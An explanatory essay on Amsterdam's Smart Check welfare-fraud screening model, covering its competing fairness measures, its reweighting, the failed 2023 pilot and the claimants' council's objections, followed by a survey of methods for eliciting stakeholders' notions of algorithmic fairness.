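In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked Amsterdam for the code and documents behind Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city handed them over at once, whereas Global Witness could study Facebook's software only from outside. Data protection law kept the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which includes interviews with people who built the system or opposed it.

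### What Smart Check looked for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to investigators if something looks wrong. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home, sometimes unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and make screening less biased than it was under caseworkers. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people have to repay any excess welfare they receive. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim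 was to prevent such debts, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The model combined the inputs into a risk score. An application that scored above 0.56 got the label "investigation-worthy" and went to investigators.

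The meaning of the label "investigation-worthy" is less clear. The model learned it from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. An investigation could end in a rejection, a lower payment or a request to correct paperwork, so the label could cover both a person who hid a bank account and one who forgot to attach a form. News reports called Smart Check a fraud algorithm, while the city's documents referred to incorrect applications.

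The percentages also differ widely. Over 50% of the training cases had the label, caseworkers flagged about 7% of people on welfare, and a council of claimants and advocates put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%.

### The Council that wanted the city to stop

That body was the Participation Council, which had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Officials presented Smart Check to the Council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled, "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" In March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

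An account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists the Council's reasons. The Council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. It thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications. It also objected in general to the city running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

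The city addressed the first objection by removing age and some other variables, then continued the project. This improved the model but did not address the other two objections, because a model with fewer inputs still scores every applicant. *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence*, Openresearch.amsterdam's guide to involving citizens in such projects, says the Council gave "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. Readers could not tell from that phrase that the Council had advised the city to stop.

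Both sides also appealed to proportionality. The city considered the system proportionate if it investigated fewer people unnecessarily than caseworkers did. The Council compared the intrusion with the size of the problem. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, the city profiles 970 other people to find them, however accurate the model is. Comparing the model with caseworkers could show whether it met the city's standard, but no test of the model could settle the Council's objection.

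Paul de Koning, the consultant who later managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have agreed, because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

### One model, four verdicts

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model and found that it was biased against migrants and men. Lighthouse Reports published enough figures on non-Dutch and Dutch applicants to judge the model by four measures.

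| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Non-Dutch ÷ Dutch | Group that looks worse treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (statistical parity) | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 | Non-Dutch |

A defender of the model could cite the second row and accurately say that its flags were wrong less often for non-Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant who had filled in everything correctly would care more about the last row, where the risk of a wrong flag is 70% higher than for a Dutch applicant.

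The measures disagree partly because the groups had different base rates, which the table makes it possible to work out. The false positive share and the false positive rate divide the same wrong flags by different totals, so dividing the first by the second gives the share of the group who needed no investigation:

- Non-Dutch: 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40.3%, so the base rate was about 60%
- Dutch: 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 53.0%, so the base rate was about 47%

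These figures cannot be the shares of all welfare applicants whose forms had problems, because caseworkers flagged so few people. They also depend on human judgement. If investigators read non-Dutch applicants' files more suspiciously, they would judge more of them worth investigating, which would raise that group's base rate. Some wrong flags would also appear correct, so the model would look fairer to non-Dutch applicants than it was. None of the four measures can reveal this, because three are calculated as if the investigators' verdicts were correct, and the fourth, statistical parity, doesn't use the verdicts.

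### Why the city chose false positive share

The city decided to equalise the false positive share because officials had considered how an unjustified investigation affects people and wanted every group to carry an equal part of that burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions and captured too little of the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

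The choice fits the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which includes a decision tree from the University of Chicago. Developers using the tree first decide whether they care about who gets selected or who suffers errors, then whether they trust the labels, and then whether the intervention punishes or helps people. For punitive systems, the tree leads to three measures. Developers who are concerned about everyone in a group, whatever the true outcome, arrive at the false positive share.

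The false positive share is easier to calculate than the false positive rate because it needs only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group. To calculate the rate, the city would have to check some unflagged applicants to find out how many had done nothing wrong.

But an equal burden on groups does not guarantee an equal risk for people who have made no mistake. Suppose the city had brought the false positive share to 12% in both groups, with the same base rates. A non-Dutch applicant with a correct application would then have had a 30% chance of a wrong flag (12 ÷ 40.3), and a Dutch applicant a 23% chance (12 ÷ 53.0). The model would have passed the city's test, but the non-Dutch applicant could still have called it unfair.

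The city should also have hesitated over the question of whether its labels could be trusted. Developers who answer "no" use counterfactual fairness instead of the error measures. The city had admitted that its labels were subjective, yet it used a measure that relies on them. The handbook may have made "yes" the easy answer, since it says that developers can generally trust the labels in most datasets.

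It also recommends asking affected people what fairness means to them before choosing a measure. The Council heard about the bias analysis, but its objections suggest that it wanted to discuss whether to build the system, a question the tree does not cover.

The handbook calls the share of a group that a model selects the "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of flags that are correct. For non-Dutch applicants in the table above, the share selected would be 53% and the share of flags that are correct would be 67%. A developer who followed the handbook's formula and a colleague who used the standard definition could report different numbers under the same name.

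### Two problems in the published audit

Lighthouse Reports defines the false positive share and the false positive rate correctly but later sometimes writes "rate" when discussing the city's progress on its chosen measure, the share. The phrase "more likely to be wrongly flagged" can describe either measure, but the two give different results for the first model. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged when the comparison covers all applicants (the share), and 70% more likely when it covers only those with nothing to investigate (the rate).

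According to the audit, when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition also always increases it by another. The impossibility results are weaker, and a better model could still come closer to meeting all the measures.

Suppose a more accurate model flagged 40% of each of the same two groups, whose base rates are 60% and 47%, and a quarter of the flags in each group were wrong. The groups would then have the same flagging rate, false discovery rate and false positive share, with 10% of each group wrongly flagged. The false positive rates would be 25% for non-Dutch applicants (10 ÷ 40.3) and 19% for Dutch applicants (10 ÷ 53.0), so that gap would fall from 18 points to 6. It could not close while the false positive shares were equal and the base rates differed.

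The audit is right that the city's own correction narrowed the gap in false positives but substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates. But this was a result of adjusting that particular model, and it is not mathematically inevitable that narrowing the first gap will widen the second.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the first model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 applicants with Western nationalities, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them investigation-worthy. If each of those 40 Western cases counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 non-Western cases counts as 0.83, both groups appear to have 50. The other 60 Western cases count as 0.83 each and the other 40 non-Western cases as 1.25, so both groups also appear to have 50 applicants with nothing to investigate.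 A model trained on these data is less likely to treat details associated with a non-Western nationality as signs that an applicant should be investigated.

Reweighting works the same way whether the original difference came from prejudiced caseworkers or from real differences in the applications. The city therefore did not need to know the source of the bias to use it, and a successful correction did not show what the source was.

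On the test data, reweighting nearly eliminated the difference in wrong flags between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. Those with non-Western nationalities had been almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. But the city had chosen to correct only for nationality. The first model had been 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and reweighting left that gap in place. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, grew.

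Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials in a letter that a model could look fair to migrants overall while treating migrant women unfairly. If the city fixed that, migrant women in certain postcodes might still be worse off. The same problem can recur in ever smaller groups, and the city had only 3,400 training cases to divide among them.

### The pilot

Sources differ on when Smart Check screened real applications. The joint investigation reports that officials planned to start in March 2023. The city's entry in the national algorithm register gives April to July, the account on Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. Some of these dates may refer to preparations or follow-up work. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications in all.

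City councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, after officials had worked on it for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the council was "being informed" and had no real say.

The register entry, City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* (an automatic translation of the Dutch for "investigation-worthiness"), states that the algorithm "only advises" and that there is no automated decision-making. According to the entry, a flagged application went to the enforcement department, where an employee checked whether it needed investigating. If it did, a second employee investigated, and a third, from the income department, decided whether to grant the benefit. Unflagged applications went straight to the income department, whose staff could still refer them to enforcement.

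"Only advises" therefore fairly describes Smart Check's part in granting or refusing welfare, but not its part in choosing whom to investigate, because the label determined which department got the file first. If the first enforcement employee sent the file straight back, the applicant might never have noticed. But the city had chosen its fairness measure because it held that a wrongful investigation harms people in itself. By that reasoning, the label could hurt an applicant even if the city later paid the benefit in full. Whether the law would treat such a label as a decision is a separate question.

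The pilot went badly by the city's own standards. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations, when the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had shown the same pattern before the pilot.

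The account on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports deserves more weight on performance because it published its data, while the city's account gives no figures. However, those data came from the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

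Lighthouse Reports and the city may disagree less about bias than they seem to. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and had wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women, a difference of 22%. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. Lighthouse Reports can therefore be right that the gap existed even if the city was also right that it could not tell whether the model discriminated. De Koning said that the city could not "definitely" rule discrimination out, and wanted another 12 months of testing.

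In early November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that the city had not shown enough need for the algorithm to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." Councillors agreed in April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to autumn 2024, which conflicts with the other accounts. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

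### How much of the failure came from differing meanings

Investigations increased because the model was trained on data in which most cases were investigation-worthy, then used to screen applications of which far fewer were. For Dutch applicants, the first model flagged about 44% of the investigation-worthy cases and 26% of the others. At those rates, if 470 of 1,000 applications were investigation-worthy, it would flag 346, most of them correctly. If only 70 were, it would still flag about 271, 240 of them wrongly. The pilot used the reweighted model, so its figures will have differed, but its cutoff of 0.56 was probably too low for the same reason. Lighthouse Reports thinks that raising the cutoff would easily have fixed this part of the problem.

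The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier tests, so a correction that suited one group of applications may have gone too far on another. Some of the gap may have been chance. A higher cutoff would have reduced wrong flags overall without necessarily making them equal across groups. None of these explanations involves a disagreement about the word "fair". Officials knew which measure they wanted to equalise, but the model failed to equalise it among real applicants.

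Unclear meaning did more damage earlier, in the label used to train the model. If two investigators disagree about what makes an application worth investigating, the model learns a mixture of their views, and nobody can say exactly what a high score predicts. Nobody has measured how much this hurt the model's accuracy. A precise definition of "worth investigating" would have made the model's errors easier to interpret, but it would not have made the training cases resemble ordinary applications.

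Different meanings of fairness explain the dispute over the project better than they explain its technical failure. Officials thought a fair system would spread wrongful checks evenly, and spent years trying to build one. The Council thought the city should not profile claimants in this way at all, so its objection would have stood even if the pilot had succeeded. An applicant could not have learned of this disagreement from the register entry. The entry is marked as last changed in September 2025, and still lists as one of the model's advantages that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

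If officials had used the Council's letter to decide whether to proceed, they could have stopped in March 2022, before the city had tested the first model for bias. They would have saved much of the money but learned less about the caseworkers.

### Back to the caseworkers

Testing the model had led the city to examine its human process in the same way, which public bodies rarely do. The city found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the pilot ended, the city resumed that process without correcting it.

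Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said this made the withdrawal "a bit like no decision". Many of de Zwart's warnings about hidden and overlapping biases also apply to caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

This argument is strong against the view that stopping Smart Check made Amsterdam's welfare checks fair. It is weaker as a case for keeping the model, which in the pilot was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers and sent more people to be investigated. It also does not show that the Council contradicted itself, since Van der Vliet said that its members had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

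The city has done less to correct human bias than it did to correct the model. It promised a report on bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Its 2024 draft letter to councillors, *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, describes the existing safeguards. A second employee checks every decision on an application, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. The second employee's check concerns the final decision, so it may do little for someone a caseworker should never have sent to investigators. The draft also contains a note about possibly adding a reference to the Smart Check analysis.

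The Council can no longer press the point, because the city abolished it in 2024 (City of Amsterdam, *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2024). Van der Vliet and other advocates had wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the constant demand for documents. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Under the city's decision tree, such a system would count as assistive, and its developers would have to look for unfairness among the people it failed to find.

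## Ways to bring the readings together, and the case for leaving terms open

Amsterdam's officials met the Participation Council three times, and the two sides still wanted to discuss different things. Researchers have developed several methods for disputes like this. Most either help people find out where they disagree or build their views into a model, but few let anyone refuse the system. There is also an older argument that people sometimes work together better if nobody settles what a shared word means.

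### Structured discussion

Mulligan and colleagues devised the Fairness Analytic, a list of questions for people from different fields who have to work on the same system. Participants write down what they mean by fairness under each of six dimensions instead of defending a definition of it. The table shows invented answers from a lender and an applicant about software that scores loan applications.

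| Dimension | What people have to specify | The lender | The applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | What fairness is for, and what its opposite is | Rewarding reliable borrowers; the opposite is prejudice | Respect; the opposite is treating her as a statistic |
| Relationship to society | Whose viewpoint matters, and where the system ends | The lender's; the system is the score | The applicant's; the system includes the loan officer and the rejection letter |
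| Unfairness | What violates fairness, who does it and what harm follows | Uneven errors in the score, which lose good customers | A refusal without reasons, which loses her a home |
| Protection | What people should get, and whom to compare | Equal accuracy for men and women | A chance to correct mistakes in her own file |
| Provision | Who must act, and how | Engineers, by adjusting the model | Managers, by giving staff time to review refusals |
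| Context | When to check, and how widely a rule applies | Before launch, with one rule for everyone | After each refusal, case by case |

Some of these differences are easy to resolve. The lender can equalise accuracy and also let applicants correct their files. But reviewing every refusal costs money, and if staff can override the score, the lender no longer has one rule for everyone.

Mulligan and colleagues applied the questions to the COMPAS dispute. They suggest that all sides might agree that fairness means giving people what they deserve, but still want different things from a risk score. The courts and the vendor wanted the same rules for everyone, and ProPublica wanted similar error rates across races. A defendant may care mostly about whether the court treats their own case justly, which group statistics can't show.

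This was an analysis of an old argument, not a trial with people in a current one, so there is no evidence yet that the Analytic shortens disputes or changes designs. The Analytic also has no step for choosing between the answers. Mulligan and colleagues left that out on purpose so that people could collaborate without reaching a consensus.

In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) arrange values in a circle for use in similar discussions. Compatible values such as privacy and security are side by side, while conflicting ones such as privacy and explainability are on opposite sides. For example, a lender that explained a refusal by describing similar applicants might reveal something about those people. A group can use the circle to anticipate this conflict, but it still has to decide how much to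 explain.

### Asking people what they want from a model

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child abuse hotline see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to investigate a call. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, developed a way to ask people what would make such a model fair. They interviewed eight social workers or social work students and four parents for about 90 minutes each, using synthetic records. Participants worked through four tasks:

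1. They compared pairs of cases without seeing the model's predictions, and decided whether the model should give one case priority or treat both alike. They also answered questions about three group measures.
2. They compared more pairs with the predictions visible and pointed out any that seemed unfair.
3. They ranked the facts that make two cases similar, then looked for similar cases with different predictions.
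4. They chose groups and checked how well the model performed on each.

The questions about group measures covered five characteristics, including the child's age and the family's race. In 67% of their answers, participants thought a fair model should have equal error rates across groups. In 43% they thought it should flag equal shares of each group, and in 42% that it should ignore the characteristic. Many also said they would not want to make the model less accurate for one group just to match another.

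The participants agreed much less about individual children. They were unanimous on only one of 14 pairs of cases, in which one allegation was clearly more serious. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six gave priority to the younger child and five treated the cases alike.

The percentages for the group measures are less informative than they look, because participants understood the questions in three ways. Some thought Cheng and colleagues were asking whether equal shares would be enough to make a model fair, others whether a fair model must have equal shares, and others whether someone should force the model to produce them. A person who likes equal shares but considers them optional could therefore give the same "no" as someone who thinks balancing the numbers is manipulation. Asking the three questions separately would be an easy improvement.

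For ethical reasons, Cheng and colleagues did not interview parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system. Those parents might judge being wrongly flagged quite differently from people who have only imagined it.

### Letting people write their own measures

Both studies of credit and hiring described earlier offered people a fixed list of fairness measures. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let 18 people without AI training write their own measures for a credit-rating model. Participants first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. After seeing eight existing measures as examples, they used a simple program to choose which groups to compare, what to compare and how large a gap to allow. If the program could not express an idea, a researcher coded it on the spot.

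The participants wrote 47 criteria:

| Type of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| Rules about what information the model uses | 18 |
| An existing measure, unchanged | 15 |
| Several existing measures combined | 8 |
| A new way to compare results | 6 |

One participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as other people with good credit. Another would include age and gender in the model but give them no weight, and would make credit history count most. Of the 15 criteria that used an existing measure unchanged, only two applied it to age or gender. An auditor who checked only legally protected characteristics would miss most of what the participants cared about.

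Criteria like these are more useful to a developer than a general wish for fairness because a computer can check them. But a precise rule can still be hard to satisfy. One participant required that changing an applicant's gender never change the prediction and that men and women get good ratings equally often. A model that ignores gender meets the first requirement. If the men in the data have more savings, it may still rate men as good more often and fail the second. The lender could lower the pass mark for women, but then changing some applicants' gender would change their results. It could instead give savings less weight, though this would probably make its predictions less accurate.

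The method also takes a lot of work. Each session lasted about 95 minutes and needed a researcher who could write code. A survey takes much less work. In *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, Burda and van Otterloo (2026) turned six definitions of fairness into 12 plain statements that people can accept or reject. A statement for equal true positive rates, for instance, might be "People who can do the job should have the same chance of being selected, whatever their group."

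The 51 responses were split on statistical parity when base rates differ, but broadly supported leaving out sensitive characteristics and having equal error rates. An employer may not be able to do both, because correcting a test that makes more mistakes about older applicants might require using their age. Respondents can easily agree with both in a survey without noticing this conflict. Burda and van Otterloo use an illustrative dataset to show how popular measures can conflict, and a survey could present respondents with such a conflict and ask what they would give up.

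### Turning judgements into limits on a model

Some people can recognise unfairness in a particular case even if they cannot define it. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, use such judgements to train a model. They show stakeholders two people, *A* and *B*, and offer four answers: treat them alike, treat *A* at least as well as *B*, treat *B* at least as well as *A*, or set no limit. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that is consistent with the answers.

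No model is likely to satisfy everyone, so the method allows some violations. Suppose that some stakeholders think *B* should do at least as well as *A* when applying for a loan. The model must satisfy:

**(*A*'s chance of a loan) − (*B*'s chance of a loan) ≤ γ + α**

Here γ is the gap the developer allows for every pair, and α is any amount by which this pair exceeds that gap. The method multiplies each excess by the share of stakeholders who wanted the limit on that pair. The average of these products over all the pairs that stakeholders saw must not exceed a budget, η.

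For example, suppose γ is 10 percentage points, η is 5 points and there are two pairs:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the chance of a loan | 30 points | 50 points |
| Excess over γ | 20 points | 40 points |
| Stakeholders who wanted the limit | 60% | 10% |
| Weighted excess | 12 points | 4 points |

The average is 8 points, so the model fails. Halving the excess in pair 1 alone would reduce the average to 5, and the model would pass. Removing the excess in pair 2 would reduce the average only to 6, which is still too high. A model can therefore pass with the larger gap unchanged, because few stakeholders objected to it. That would be a serious flaw if the 10% were the only people on the panel who had ever been refused a loan. The developer also strongly influences the result by choosing γ and η.

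Jung and colleagues tried a simpler version with 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 pairs of defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data and said whether the model should treat the two defendants equally. The students were not people affected by the model, and the study was mainly a test of the algorithm. The model could come much closer to some students' idea of fairness with only slightly more errors, but for other students this made it much less accurate.

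The students set 1,432 limits in total. The model could keep its lowest error rate if it violated them by about 25% on average, which Jung and colleagues take to mean that roughly a quarter of the limits caused all the difficulty. A developer who dropped those limits could discard the most important objections. For example, a student who thought police had watched one of two defendants more closely might want them treated equally despite their very different records. That limit would conflict with the arrest data because the student did not trust the data.

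### What to do when people disagree

A weighted average resolves disagreements without discussion. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people discuss them. Eighteen people without AI training each chose their favourite fairness measures for a credit model, then met in three teams to agree on a choice.

Two measures, counterfactual fairness and conditional statistical parity, were popular in every team. Conditional statistical parity requires equal shares of good ratings among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same kind of job.

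The first team voted to narrow the list, then split three to three between these two measures. The second team accepted only unanimous decisions, and nobody changed their mind. In the third team's debate, a few members did most of the talking. All three teams eventually combined the measures. The first two would start with conditional statistical parity and use individual measures as a backup, while the third would start with counterfactual fairness.

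The order could matter to an applicant. Suppose a model satisfies conditional statistical parity, but 3% of applicants would get a different rating if they were of the other sex. The third team would look at those cases first. A member of the first team suggested using counterfactual fairness "when I see a complaint", but few of the 3% would complain, because they have no way of knowing that their sex affected their rating.

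Voting has problems of its own. Cheng and colleagues mention the Borda rule, which gives each option points based on its place in each person's ranking. For example, if five people ranked three food pantries, a pantry could get two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third.

| | Three people's ranking | Two people's ranking | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1st | 3rd | 6 |
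| Centre | 2nd | 1st | 7 |
| South | 3rd | 2nd | 2 |

Centre wins, although most people put North first. Centre may be a good compromise, because nobody ranks it last. But if an official takes South off the list and gives one point for first place, North beats Centre by three points to two, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

Someone therefore has to decide who takes part, what the options are and how to count the votes before participants can decide anything. In the credit study, Luo and colleagues made those choices and included no lenders, who would have paid for any extra defaults. A different panel might have reached a different agreement, and no bank had promised to use the result.

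### Being consulted and being able to refuse

The developers of a real system can ignore even a unanimous panel if it has only an advisory role. Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city to stop but not force it to. At Kiva, employees helped design the measures, but borrowers did not.

People without a formal veto can sometimes block a system anyway. Boston's public schools used an algorithm to propose new start times, which were meant to reduce spending on buses, improve racial equity and suit the sleep patterns of different age groups. Cheng and colleagues explain that the design did not account for the burden on families with children at several schools, especially lower-income parents who could not easily change their working hours. The schools did not adopt the plan because it lacked support. Parents are a large group and hard for a city to ignore, but welfare applicants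 have much less political influence and could lose their income if they refuse to cooperate.

Voters in California did have a formal veto. In 2018 the state passed a law, SB 10, that would have replaced money bail with a system based on risk assessments. Opponents collected enough signatures to suspend it until a referendum, and voters rejected it in November 2020. The bail industry, which would have lost its business, led the campaign for a vote. Some civil rights groups also opposed the law because they distrusted the risk tools.

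A veto gives designers a strong reason to deal with objections early, but this one did not let voters abolish money bail and reject the algorithm at the same time. Defendants who could not afford bail therefore remained in jail. The result also does not show what voters thought of the risk tools. As in Amsterdam, stopping a new system meant keeping an old one that many critics of the new system also considered unfair.

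These cases show that consultation is a poor substitute for the power to refuse a system when people object to the whole project, as the Participation Council did. The cases are too few and too different to show whether systems turn out fairer when affected people have that power.

There are options between advice and a veto. A city could let a council of claimants delay a project until officials have answered each objection in public, with elected councillors making the final decision. In Amsterdam, this would have brought the dispute to the city council a year earlier, before the pilot began, though the claimants might still not have got their way.

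### Why people might leave a word open

Opponents of California's bail law could vote the same way without agreeing on what was wrong with it. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that much of law and politics depends on agreements like this. For example, people can support the same measure to protect an endangered species even if some think nature has value in itself, others want stable ecosystems, and others think the species might one day provide a medicine.

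Sunstein argues that agreements with modest reasons save time and let people show respect for each other's deepest beliefs. The losing side loses only one decision, instead of hearing that its whole outlook is wrong. He also thinks such agreements are easier to revise as people's views change.

The same approach could work for automated systems. Two people may agree that a lender should ignore whether applicants have a telephone, one because it seems irrelevant and the other because considering it disadvantages poor people. A police chief and a civil rights lawyer might both support text messages about court dates. The teams in the credit study did something similar. One member of the first team thought group measures gave some people an undeserved advantage, and another thought preferring individual measures was selfish, but both accepted the combination.

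Organisations also leave words open for their own purposes. In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argues that a vague goal can unite people who would disagree about a precise one, and can make change easier. An agency whose lawyers, engineers and caseworkers all support "fair screening" can at least get them to discuss it together. If it first made them choose a formula, some might never join.

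However, people can agree on a word without agreeing on what to do. Sunstein notes that people often share a general principle but disagree about particular cases. Two people who agree to remove a question from a loan form have settled what the lender will do, but if they agree only that the form should be fair, they have left that decision to someone else.

When a term is left open, the decision about what it means may fall to a programmer. Mulligan and colleagues point out that fairness gets its meaning through work such as writing "a definition, an equation, a line of code". Before the California referendum, the state funded 16 county pilots of risk tools, partly to "assess any bias". That phrase doesn't specify a measure, so whoever ran the assessment would have to choose one. Eisenberg recognised that vague language can also help powerful people keep their position and deny responsibility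 later.

A contract can have the same effect. Suppose a city buys fraud-screening software and requires only that it treat two groups of claimants fairly. The supplier finds that the software's flags are right 60% of the time in both groups, so it reports that the software is fair. But the software flags 40% of the claimants who have done nothing wrong in one group and 17% in the other, as in the invented court example. The supplier has still met the contract, and claimants don't find out which meaning of "fair" it used until they are investigated.

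One formula is unlikely to suit every case that a general law has to cover, so it makes sense to leave the term open in the law and define it for each system before anyone signs a contract. This early definition does not help people who object to the whole system. Those who choose the definition should record who objected and when they will review it.

If the city in the example had asked for equal error rates as well as equally reliable flags, the supplier would have had to explain that it could not deliver both when base rates differ. The city could then have asked the claimants which they would give up, or whether they wanted the software at all.
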